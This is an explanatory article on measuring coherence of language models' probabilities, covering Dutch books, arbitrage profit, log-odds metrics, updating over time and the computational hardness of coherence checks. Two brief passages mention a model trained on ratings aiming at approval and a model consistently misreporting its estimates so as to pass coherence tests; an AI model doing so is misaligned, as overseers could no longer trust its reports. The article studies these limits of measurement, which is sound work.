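# Coherence of AI Models' Probabilities: Exact Consistency, Approximate Consistency and Tolerance Thresholds

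## What coherent probabilities are, and what counts as a model's belief

A set of probabilities is coherent when a single probability distribution could assign all of them. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this idea in the 1920s and 1930s to work out what a rational person's degrees of belief must look like. Researchers now also use it to test large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which answer related questions separately, with nothing to force the answers to agree. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and, in a fresh conversation, a probability of 0.4 that it will not. Either number is reasonable alone, but together they are incoherent because they add up to 1.1, and the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1.

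A model that gives rain a probability of 0.70 and no rain 0.40 can be made to lose money whatever the weather. If each probability is the model's fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, a bettor can sell it both tickets for 1.10, pay out 1 whether or not it rains, and keep 0.10. A set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that guarantees them a loss is called a Dutch book. If the two probabilities had added up to 0.9, the bettor would have bought both tickets instead. In the textbook example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the loss is smaller, because a person who gives 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation pays $1.02 for tickets that return exactly $1.

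Safety researchers care about coherence because several proposals for safer AI, including LawZero's Scientist AI, rely on a model that estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. These proposals can build the estimate for a hard question from the model's answers to easier ones. Potash points out in *Latent Coherence* (2026) that if those answers are incoherent, the estimate depends on how the question is split up.

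### The coherent set and de Finetti's theorem

An event is anything that may or may not happen and that someone can ask about. A possible world specifies which events happen and which don't. If the events are "rain" and "wind", there are four possible worlds. If they are "rain" and "no rain", there are only two, because exactly one of them must happen. Each world can be written as a list with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't, so the worlds for "rain" and "no rain" are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

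A probability distribution assigns the worlds nonnegative weights that add up to one. The probability of an event is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens. The coherent set contains every list of probabilities that can be produced this way, and these are the weighted averages of the lists of ones and zeros. For the rain questions, the set contains the pairs (p, 1 − p), which form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The pair (0.7, 0.4) lies a little off that line.

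By de Finetti's theorem, probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. If a single distribution produced all the prices, every ticket costs its average payoff under that distribution, so any collection of bets has an average profit of zero and cannot win in every world. Incoherent prices lie outside the coherent set. Because that set is convex (it has no dents), a flat surface can separate it from those prices. The direction at right angles to the surface gives the amount to stake on each event, and bets in those amounts win in every world. For (0.7, 0.4), the stakes on the two events are equal, which gives the pair of tickets above.

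A Dutch book can involve a range and its parts as well as a statement and its negation. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about future stock returns. In one case the model gave 0.4000 to a return between one standard deviation below zero and zero, 0.3833 to a return between zero and one standard deviation above zero, and 0.8167 to the whole range. The two parts add up to 0.7833, so anyone who buys tickets on the parts and sells a ticket on the whole at these prices keeps about 0.033 whatever the return is.

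Because the theorem holds in both directions, a check for Dutch books tests everything the probability rules imply about a given set of answers. Andrews (2026) emphasizes in *Revealed Rationality* that once a set of answers passes, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. The check also works on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, because it doesn't use outcomes. However, it covers only the questions that were asked, and adding a question can reveal an inconsistency but never remove one.

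### Coherence over time

The rain example concerns probabilities at a single time. A further requirement ties today's probability to later ones. Suppose the model gives rain 0.7 tonight and will receive a barometer reading in the morning, with even chances, by its own estimate, of a fall or a rise. If it would answer 0.9 after a fall and 0.5 after a rise, the average is 0.7 and matches tonight's figure. If it would answer 0.6 after a rise, the average is 0.75, and tonight's 0.7 conflicts with the model's own future answers. The rule is that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities expected after new evidence, with each weighted by the chance of that evidence:

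P(rain) = P(fall) × P(rain after a fall) + P(rise) × P(rain after a rise).

The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a breach of the principle in its title with witch trials in which an accused woman's guilt was inferred whether she fled or stayed. If every possible observation would raise a probability, the probability was too low to begin with.

Here too a bookmaker can profit, though the bets have to be spread over time. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example in which an agent is sure to lose 2 cents. The agent gives some piece of evidence a probability of 0.2. It prices a ticket that pays one dollar if a statement is true at 50 cents, conditional on the evidence appearing, but will price the same ticket at 60 cents once the evidence has appeared. The bookmaker sells the agent, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the evidence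 appears. The bookmaker also buys the conditional one-dollar ticket from the agent for 50 cents, to be refunded if the evidence does not appear. If the evidence does not appear, the agent loses the 2 cents it paid for the small ticket. If the evidence appears, the agent gains 8 cents on the small ticket but then buys back the one-dollar ticket for 10 cents more than it sold it for, so it again loses 2 cents, whether or not the statement is true.

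A system can pass every test at a single time and still fail this one, because its probabilities may be consistent before and after new data arrive while the update between them is wrong. Exact Bayesian conditioning, which replaces each probability with the conditional probability given the new data, satisfies the rule automatically. Most machine-learning models update in some other way, as *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) observes, so they have no such guarantee. The paper also treats the property as local, meaning that a model may have it for one target and one kind of evidence and lack it for others.

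### Calibration and accuracy are different properties

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. Coherence does not guarantee calibration. A forecaster in a desert who gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.5 each every day is coherent but badly calibrated, because it rains on far fewer than half of the days.

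Conversely, a model's probabilities can be calibrated but incoherent. In the rain example, suppose half of all days are cloudy, with rain on 60% of them, and half are stormy, with rain on 80%. When asked for the probability of rain, the model answers 0.7 every day, and it rains on 70% of days. When asked for the probability of no rain, it answers 0.4 on cloudy days and 0.2 on stormy ones, which also matches the frequencies. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but on every cloudy day they add up to 1.1, so the bettor profits. Li, He and Li (2026) conclude in *Beyond Calibration* that calibration on one form of question does not establish agreement between forms, so an automated system's action can depend on whether the question was phrased positively or negatively.

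Coherence also differs from accuracy, which is closeness to the truth in each case. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is coherent about any set of events but very inaccurate. A model can also be very accurate and still slightly incoherent, for example if it gives 0.99 to a true statement and 0.02 to its negation.

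### Where a model's probability comes from

All of this assumes that the model has a probability for rain. "An LLM has no single probability for an answer," Li and colleagues write, and the number depends on the elicitation, which is the method used to obtain it. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. So there are several places to look for a probability of rain.

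The simplest candidate for a model's belief is the number it writes when asked for a probability. The model's output is sampled randomly, so asking again may produce a different number. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that a single report cannot directly reveal a credence, the philosophers' term for a degree of belief. Asking many times and looking at the spread of answers only partly helps, because the spread depends on the temperature, a setting the user can change to sharpen or flatten the token probabilities. Keeling and Street think the temperature used in training may be a non-arbitrary choice, but they still see no positive reason to think the spread tracks a credence.

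An experimenter can also get a probability without having the model write one. After a question such as "Will it rain tomorrow?", the network computes a probability for "yes" as the next token and another for "no", and the experimenter can read these directly. Another method is to train a probe, a small separate model that estimates from the network's internal activations how likely a statement is to be true. Probes are known to pick up on things other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, report that one such method's accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences.

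These readings disagree on the same questions. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to 0.26 less than one on average, while its written probabilities summed to 0.05 more than one. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared how well token probabilities, probes and written percentages detect a model's own wrong answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, token probabilities scored 0.72 to 0.84, probes 0.58 to 0.72, and written percentages 0.50 to 0.59. The written percentages also took only 3 to 19 distinct values, while the token probabilities took hundreds or more.

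Earlier comparisons disagree on whether the probabilities a model writes out are worse than those elicited in other ways. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which method appears better can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers are identical. A finding of incoherence therefore applies to a model together with the method used to elicit its probabilities.

### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

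In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of rationality apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs falls short of such a norm, but a toaster does not, because none applies to it. They answer by considering what a model's internal states are for. A belief is defective if it is false. In a purely pre-trained model, one trained only to predict text, the states serve to capture the training data, so a state that does this well is not defective even if it represents something false. Because the training data contradict themselves, requiring such a model to be coherent would mean requiring it to capture them less well.

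Fine-tuning a model on human ratings that reward truthful answers can make truth a standard for its states, and Hofweber and colleagues hold that coherence norms then apply to the model as they do to people. For degrees of belief, they rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. If a set of probabilities is scored by its squared distance from the truth, with a true statement counted as 1 and a false one as 0, then for any incoherent set there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible world. For example, suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.4. The squared distance is 0.25 if it rains and 0.85 if it does not. The coherent pair (0.65, 0.35) has distances of 0.245 and 0.845. It is closer to the truth in both cases, so anyone who aims at truth has no reason to keep the first pair.

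To apply this to a model, they define its credences from token probabilities. The model's credence in p is the total probability of all the ways it could assent to the question "Is it the case that p?", divided by the total probability of all the ways it could assent or dissent. A model can be incoherent under this definition, because its credences in a statement and its negation come from separate questions and need not add up to one.

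Keeling and Street object to a rule of the same form. Suppose a model puts 0.30 on "yes", 0.10 on "no" and 0.50 on "probably". The rule returns 0.75 and ignores the most likely reply, "probably", even though it expresses an attitude to the statement just as "yes" does. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out such hedged replies so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. That is a reasonable basis for a definition, but it gives little reason to think that the result measures strength of belief. Keeling and Street add that different wordings of the same question produce different token probabilities, and the rule doesn't specify which wording is right. They think it is plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive.

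Their objections concern measurement and do not affect the argument from truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has a weakness, because human raters reward what they believe to be true, and a model trained on their ratings may aim at approval instead. They also concede that a fine-tuned model remains under pressure to fit its incoherent training text, so an observed inconsistency may reflect that pressure rather than a lapse of rationality. And they doubt that norms for changing beliefs over time apply to present models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, supplied evidence as text in the prompt and found that larger pre-trained models update more consistently with the theorem than smaller ones. This suggests that text in the prompt can be treated as a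 model's evidence, although a model's behaviour can conform to a rule without being subject to it.

Other researchers set the norms aside and test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behavior. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently framed requests about each of several hundred cases, drawn from kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, but most asked for a decision. They then tried to explain all of a model's replies about a case with one hidden number, its supposed degree of belief. For highly capable models, a number inferred from some replies ranked the others correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. A single written probability had more than 90% of that predictive power for the best models but much less for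 weak ones, which may partly explain why *Knowing Without Naming* found written numbers so uninformative.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times, and found that about half of the variation in the final probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. Conflicting answers from separate conversations may therefore come from runs that are each internally coherent. Andrews similarly questions why a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with the same model playing a novelist, and recommends testing coherence within one fixed role.

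Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic can accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The cautious view does not need to settle this. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. Similarly, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence, but usually only a modest distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, and treats that as enough to make the formal framework useful. The cautious view is sufficient for someone who has to act on the numbers, because the bettor's 0.10 depends only on the stated prices. Its limitation is that a model that misreported its estimates in a consistent way would pass every test of this kind.

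## Measuring the distance from coherence

The bettor who sold the model one ticket on rain at 0.70 and one on no rain at 0.40 made a guaranteed profit of 0.10. Selling ten of each would have made 1.00, although the model's answers would be no more incoherent. A guaranteed profit can therefore measure incoherence only if the bets are limited in size. Andrews and Sarkar allow fractions of a ticket and limit the total number of tickets bought and sold to one. Their measure, the arbitrage profit, is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee within that limit.

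### Computing the arbitrage profit

The calculation starts from a list of the possible worlds and a table of which events happen in each. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a stock's return could fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, between 0 and 1, or outside both ranges, so three worlds are enough.

| Event | World 1: between −1 and 0 | World 2: between 0 and 1 | World 3: outside the range | Model's probability |
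|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 |

The bettor then chooses a stake for each event, which is the number of tickets to buy, or a negative number for tickets to sell. Write bᵢ for the stake on event i, pᵢ for the model's probability and Mᵢⱼ for the table's entry for event i in world j. A ticket costs pᵢ and pays Mᵢⱼ, so the bettor's profit in world j is

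b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ).

The aim is to maximize the profit in the worst world while keeping the total size of the stakes, |b₁| + … + |bₙ|, to at most 1. Adding another unknown, t, requiring it to be no larger than the profit in any world, and maximizing it turns this into a linear program, a problem whose goal and constraints contain the unknowns only in sums with fixed coefficients. Standard software solves such problems. As Andrews notes, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of events and worlds, although the number of worlds may be enormous.

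For the rain answers, the best plan is to sell half a ticket on each event. The bettor receives 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whatever the weather, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05. Unequal stakes lower the guaranteed profit. For example, a bettor who sells 0.6 of a rain ticket and 0.4 of a no-rain ticket receives 0.58 but pays out 0.60 if it rains.

For the stock answers, the bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part of the range and sells a third of a ticket on the whole. The parts cost 0.2611 together, and the whole sells for 0.2722. The payoffs cancel in all three worlds, so the bettor makes a profit of 0.0111. This best plan uses only three of the model's 14 answers about this return.

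### Why the profit is also a distance

The arbitrage profit equals the smallest number d for which the answers can be made coherent by changing each one by at most d. The two rain answers must fall by 0.10 in total. Splitting the change equally lowers each by 0.05 and gives (0.65, 0.35), so d = 0.05. In the stock example, a gap of 0.0334 is split equally among three answers, so each part rises by 0.0111 and the whole falls by the same amount.

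Half of this equality follows from the averaging argument behind de Finetti's theorem. Suppose some coherent set of answers lies within d of the model's answers. At those coherent prices, the bettor's average profit would be zero. Switching to the model's prices changes the price of each ticket by at most d, and the bettor trades at most one ticket in all, so the average profit is at most d. A profit guaranteed in every world cannot exceed the average, so it is also at most d.

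The other half follows from a game in which an opponent picks a distribution over the worlds and the bettor picks the stakes. If the bettor moves second, the bettor does best by putting the entire stake on the event for which the distribution and the model differ most, which earns that difference on average. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible, and the bettor earns d. If the bettor moves first, the opponent replies with the worst world for those stakes, and the bettor earns the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar's proof rests on the minimax theorem, which implies that the bettor earns the same amount whoever moves first.

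The score is easy to interpret when treated as a distance. For example, rounding answers to four decimal places moves each one by at most 0.00005, so rounding alone cannot give coherent answers an arbitrage profit above 0.00005.

### Other limits on the bets give other distances

A cap on the total stake is only one way to limit the bets. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) separates the choice of how to measure the size of a single bet from the choice of how to combine the sizes of several. In one of its examples, a person offers to pay 0.6 for a ticket on an event and 0.6 for a ticket on its complement. The guaranteed loss is 0.1 if the stakes may total at most one, and 0.2 if each stake may be as large as one. Under the same two limits, the guaranteed losses for the rain answers are 0.05 and 0.10.

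De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, showed which distance equals the sure loss under each limit on stakes. When the total stake is capped, the loss equals the largest single change, as above. If each stake is instead capped at one, the loss equals the sum of all the changes, because the bettor can profit from every difference at once. They thus proved that the distances computer scientists had been using to repair databases of conflicting probabilities equal the sure losses philosophers had been calculating.

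The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose models A and B each give probabilities of rain and no rain for ten cities. Model A's two answers add up to 1.10 for one city and to exactly 1 for the other nine, while model B's add up to 1.06 for every city. Model A looks worse if we measure the largest change needed to any answer (0.05 for A and 0.03 for B), but B looks worse if we add up the changes (0.10 for A and 0.60 for B). The largest change suits someone who will act on single answers, and the sum suits someone who will combine many of them. For cases in between, *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives each question a weight, fixed in advance, and caps the stake on it at that weight. The guaranteed profit from betting against the model is then the weighted sum of the changes.

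Schervish and colleagues also consider limits on what one side of the bet could lose. When the bettor sells one ticket on rain and one on no rain, the model risks 0.70 on one and 0.40 on the other, or 1.10 in all. The bettor risks 0.30 and 0.60, or 0.90 in all. Dividing the bettor's profit of 0.10 by these totals gives 0.091 and 0.111. De Bona and Finger show that a limit on the model's risk corresponds to proportional changes in its probabilities. Here, lowering each answer by one eleventh (about 0.091) of its value makes the two add up to 1.

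However, scores of this kind can jump when a probability changes only slightly. If a model gives a contradiction a probability of 0.001, it is certain to lose the whole price of the ticket, so its loss divided by its risk is 1, the same as if it had answered 0.9. If it answers exactly 0, the score is 0. The arbitrage profit in these three cases is 0.001, 0.9 and 0, so it is a much better scale for setting a tolerance.

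The linear program can also handle conditional questions if the bettor cancels the bet whenever the condition fails. A model can then get a low score even when its answers disagree widely about what would follow a rare event. Suppose a model gives a storm a probability of 0.01, a flood given a storm 0.9, and a storm with a flood 0.004. Given the first two answers, the third should be 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Restoring coherence by changing only the conditional answer would mean cutting it from 0.9 to 0.4. Yet the arbitrage profit is only 0.0017 per ticket, because a bettor has to trade 2.9 tickets to gain 0.005. De Bona and Finger explain that this method weights the error in a conditional answer by the probability of the condition.

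### Gaps in probability and gaps in log-odds

The arbitrage profit gives equal weight to a change from 0.50 to 0.60 and a change from 0.01 to 0.11, although the second makes the event eleven times as probable. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a metric that weights them differently. It replaces the seller of fixed-price tickets with a market maker, a trader who adjusts the price as others trade. A bettor who moves the probability of an event from the model's answer p to a new value r earns log r − log p if the event happens and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it does not. Each purchase raises the price of the next, so the profit stays finite without any cap on stakes, unless the model is certain of things that cannot all be true.

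For a question with answer p and its negation with answer q, the largest guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

With the rain answers, the bettor moves the price of rain from 0.70 to 0.652 and the price of no rain from 0.40 to 0.348, and earns about 0.011 whether or not it rains. The new price of rain is halfway in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), between the model's direct answer, 0.7, and the 0.6 implied by its answer about no rain.

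A given difference in probability is a larger difference in log-odds near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Paleka and colleagues compare two pairs of answers to a question and its negation, (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01). Both sums differ from 1 by 0.10, so both pairs have an arbitrage profit of 0.05. But the first pair implies probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 for the same event, which differ by about 0.4 in log-odds. The second implies 0.89 and 0.99, which differ by about 2.5. The market-maker metric is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

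This metric is also a distance to the coherent set. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, consider several ways of penalizing the difference between an answer p and a coherent probability r. One penalty is

r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p)),

which is the extra surprise to expect from using p when the true probability is r. They find the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total penalty and use that total as the measure of incoherence. By a theorem of Predd and colleagues, which they restate, this nearest set earns a better logarithmic score than the original answers in every possible world, by at least the total penalty. A bettor who moves the prices there is therefore sure of that much. No other prices can guarantee more, because under the distribution behind the nearest set the average profit is never above the total penalty.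 For unconditional questions, the two measures are thus the same number. Joyce's argument about squared distance has the same structure: replacing (0.7, 0.4) with (0.65, 0.35) improved the score by 0.005 in either weather, and 0.005 is 0.05² + 0.05².

Hess and Levine also derive an approximation for small gaps between a question and its negation. If p + q differs from 1 by g, the distance is roughly

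g² / ((1 − p + q)(1 + p − q)).

The denominator shrinks when one answer is close to 0 and the other close to 1, so the same gap gives a higher score. The gap is squared, so a gap one tenth as large gives a score about one hundredth as large. The answers (0.5, 0.51) score about 0.0001. A tolerance on this scale therefore looks much stricter than it is.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the metric reaches 0.01. They acknowledge that they had to pick some threshold, and based theirs on a forecaster who gives the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election. The metric is more sensitive near 0 and 1, but checks can still pass despite large disagreements about rare events. Suppose a model gives a dangerous side effect a probability of 0.0001 and gives its absence 0.99, which implies a risk of 0.01. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, but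 the metric is about 0.008, so the check passes. The arbitrage profit is about 0.005. The log-odds of the two estimates differ by 4.6, so a limit on that difference would catch the problem. But the difference is infinite if one estimate is exactly 0 or 1 and the other is not.

The metric also provides a common unit for different kinds of check. Paleka and colleagues apply it to ten logical rules, including those for negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities. They score each small group of related questions separately and add up the profits. Andrews and Sarkar instead enter all the answers into one linear program, which also finds inconsistencies that appear only when several groups are combined.

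### Measuring incoherence between updates

Incoherence over time is the gap between a model's current prediction and the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. Reason and colleagues measure this gap by the total variation distance D, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. In the barometer example, the model's probability of rain is 0.7 tonight and is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6 in the morning. The average morning probability is 0.75, so D is 0.05.

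A bettor can exploit this with three trades at the model's own prices:

1. Tonight, the bettor sells the model a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. The model's price is 0.30.
2. Also tonight, the bettor buys from the model a contract that pays whatever the model will charge for a dry-weather ticket in the morning. That will be 0.10 or 0.40, so the model asks 0.25.
3. In the morning, the bettor buys a dry-weather ticket from the model and pays for it with the money from the contract.

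The two dry-weather tickets cancel, and the model has lost 0.05 whatever the barometer and the weather do.

Here too the loss depends on the scale of the bets. Reason and colleagues require the model always to hold enough money to cover the most it could owe on what it has sold. If the model starts with wealth 1 and the bettor trades a tickets of each kind, the model has 1 − 0.05a left after the first two trades and may owe up to a. The largest permitted a is therefore 1/1.05, and the loss is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8% of the model's wealth. In general, the maximum sure loss is D/(1 + D), which is almost equal to D when D is small. Reason and colleagues prove that no other trades under the same rules can extract more.

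For predictions with many possible outcomes, D is hard to estimate from a limited number of trial updates. Reason and colleagues therefore also propose an incoherence ratio, which requires only the model's own predictions. They draw imaginary data from the model's current forecast, update the model on them, record the new prediction and repeat. The ratio is the squared distance between the current prediction and the average new prediction, divided by the average squared distance of the new predictions from their average. They use imaginary data because, with real data, the ratio would reflect inaccuracy as well as inconsistency.

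In the barometer example, the average prediction shifts by 0.05 and the individual predictions lie 0.15 from their average, so the ratio is 0.0025/0.0225, or about 0.11. If the morning answers were 0.76 and 0.74 instead, the average would still be 0.75 and the maximum sure loss would be unchanged, but the ratio would rise to 25, because nearly all of the movement would be a predictable shift. Conversely, random noise in the updating lowers the ratio without removing any of the shift. Reason and colleagues use the ratio only to rank models on the same problem. The sure loss is a better basis for a limit that must have the same meaning across problems.

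### Adding questions

When an evaluator adds a question to a set, the arbitrage profit cannot fall, because the bettor can put nothing on the new question and keep the old profit. De Bona and Finger prove this property, monotonicity, for a family of distances that includes the largest change and the sum of changes.

The increase can be large even if the new answer looks harmless, as in this example adapted from De Bona and Finger. A model gives rain with wind a probability of 0.51 and rain without wind 0.50. These add up to 1.01, and lowering each by 0.005 is enough to make them coherent. The evaluator then asks for the probability of rain, and the model gives 0.8. This is compatible with either of the earlier answers taken alone. But the probabilities of the two kinds of rain must add up to the probability of rain, so the gap is now 0.21 and each of the three answers has to move by 0.07.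 The measured incoherence is 14 times as large as before.

Adding questions to a set therefore never lowers a model's score, and a model that meets a tolerance on one set may exceed it on a larger one. A tolerance has to be stated with the set of questions it applies to, and two models' scores are comparable only if both models answered the same questions.

A fixed limit on the sum of changes also tends to become harder to meet as a set grows, which is a reason to use an average instead. Thimm (2009), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, lists monotonicity among the properties that a measure should have, and proposes the sum of changes as a measure that has them. He also divides the sum by the number of statements to keep scores between 0 and 1, and writes that this version has the same properties. However, it isn't monotonic, because adding a statement can lower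 the average. The rain answers need changes of 0.10 in total, or 0.05 per answer. If the evaluator adds a question about an unrelated coin toss and the model answers 0.5, the average falls to 0.033, although the model is just as inconsistent about rain. With enough such questions, an evaluator could bring any model's average below any positive tolerance.

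## Computational limits on holding and checking coherent probabilities

Adding questions to a set can reveal more incoherence but cannot remove any, so the most demanding test would cover every question a model could answer. No model could pass it, because some of the questions would be mathematical, and coherence requires assigning probability 1 to every mathematical truth and 0 to every mathematical falsehood.

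### Certainty about every logical truth

A logical truth holds in every possible world, so every probability distribution assigns it a probability of 1 and assigns a contradiction 0. The same goes for arithmetic if every possible world has to obey it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the statement that 8,633 is prime. The number equals 89 × 97, so the statement is false in every possible world. A bettor who sells the model a ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 if the statement is true is certain to keep the 0.80. The only coherent probability is 0, and unless the model guesses this, it has to work out that 8,633 is composite.

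Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, complained in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. That year, Ian Hacking proposed a weaker theory in which a statement counts as possible for a person until that person knows it to be false. Under this theory, someone who has not tried to factor 8,633 can give 0.8 without being irrational. The drawback is that coherence depends on what the person has already worked out.

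Anyone who tests a model also chooses which worlds to count as possible. An evaluator who doesn't know the factors of 8,633 will include a world in which it is prime, and the model's probability of 0.8 that it is prime will pass as coherent. A measured incoherence of zero therefore means only that the answers fit the logical relations the evaluator entered.

No program, however much computing it uses, can calculate coherent probabilities for all arithmetical statements while giving the axioms probability 1. If one could, another program could go through the statements in order and accept each one or its negation, whichever was more probable given everything accepted so far. This second program would settle every statement without contradicting itself, which is impossible by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by Rosser.

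### Why checking a finite set is hard

A coherence check on a finite set of yes-or-no questions always finishes, but it may take far too long. Thimm sets up the check with one unknown for each possible world, which is that world's weight. In his example, B has a probability of 0.5, A has a probability of 0.5 given B, and A has an overall probability of 0.1. These conflict because A and B together would have a probability of 0.25, which is more than A has alone. The example has only four possible worlds, but 30 logically independent events have more than a billion, and 60 have about a billion billion.

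Better software can avoid listing all the worlds in many cases, but probably not in all. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) draws on results from 1988 and 1991 showing that checking coherence is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time limited by some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proof is a distribution over at most n + 1 worlds that produces all n answers. Such a distribution exists whenever the answers are coherent, and a computer can check it by adding up the weights. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time method for this problem would give one for every problem in NP.

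Checking coherence is hard because it can require solving a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to take a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", and decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets all of them. If a model gives every condition a probability of 1, its answers are coherent exactly when such an assignment exists, so a fast coherence check would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

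Checking coherence remains hard even when a little incoherence is acceptable. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists of conditions that some world meets completely from lists of which no world meets much more than 7/8. If a model assigns probability 1 to every condition on a list of the second kind, a bettor who spreads the sale of one ticket evenly over the conditions receives 1 and pays out little more than 7/8. It is therefore NP-hard even to separate perfectly coherent answers from those that allow an arbitrage profit of 0.12.

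Calculating coherent probabilities is at least as hard as checking them. A Bayesian network builds a joint distribution from small tables, each giving the chance of one event given a few others. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (Emerson, 2026) cites Dan Roth's 1996 result that exact inference in such networks is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. If a fair coin sets each of the problem's n variables, the probability that all its conditions hold is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so calculating that probability gives the count.

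Rough estimates of probabilities are also hard to compute. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each variable to true or false, and one extra fair coin is tossed. Someone then reports that either the extra coin landed heads and the variables meet all the conditions, or it landed tails and every variable is true. If there are k solutions, the probability of heads given this report is k/(k + 1). This is 0 without a solution and at least 0.5 with one, so an estimate accurate to within 0.2 would show whether the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Simulating the coins doesn't help, because the reported event is too rare to show up in a feasible number of trials.

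### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Until October 2026, most complexity theorists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. An OpenAI model then refuted it, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their complexity theory blog. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). For a million variables, √log n is about 4, so the exponent is still about 250,000, ignoring constants.

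Lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported, including any based on the argument that checking coherence must take fully exponential time because 3-SAT does. But the new algorithm may speed up coherence checks less than it speeds up 3-SAT, because rewriting a coherence problem as a 3-SAT problem adds variables.

Checking coherence remains NP-complete however long 3-SAT takes to solve, because the translation from 3-SAT to coherence doesn't depend on that time. A polynomial-time coherence check would still prove that P = NP, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. Whether P = NP remains an open question.

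### The ladder of local coherence

An evaluator who cannot check a whole set of probabilities for coherence can check small groups within it. Dragonevskiy measures incoherence at level k as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee by combining bets on at most k questions linked by a rule of inference. Level 2 covers a question and its negation, or the same question in two wordings. Level 3 adds groups such as two statements and their conjunction. The measure never decreases as k increases, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit when the bettor may combine bets on every question.

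For any fixed k, the check takes polynomial time. A set of 1,000 questions contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, each of which needs a tiny linear program. But it also contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, so the method is practical only when k is small or the rules permit few groups.

Answers can pass at one level and fail badly at the next. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 to each of these statements about three servers:

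- Exactly one of A and B is running.
- Exactly one of B and C is running.
- Exactly one of A and C is running.

Any two of the statements can be true together. For example, if A and C are running and B is not, the first two hold. But each server is either running or not, so at least two of the three servers must be in the same state, which makes at least one statement false. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each statement receives 1, pays out at most 2/3 and keeps at least 1/3. The level-2 measure for these answers is 0 and the level-3 measure is 0.33.

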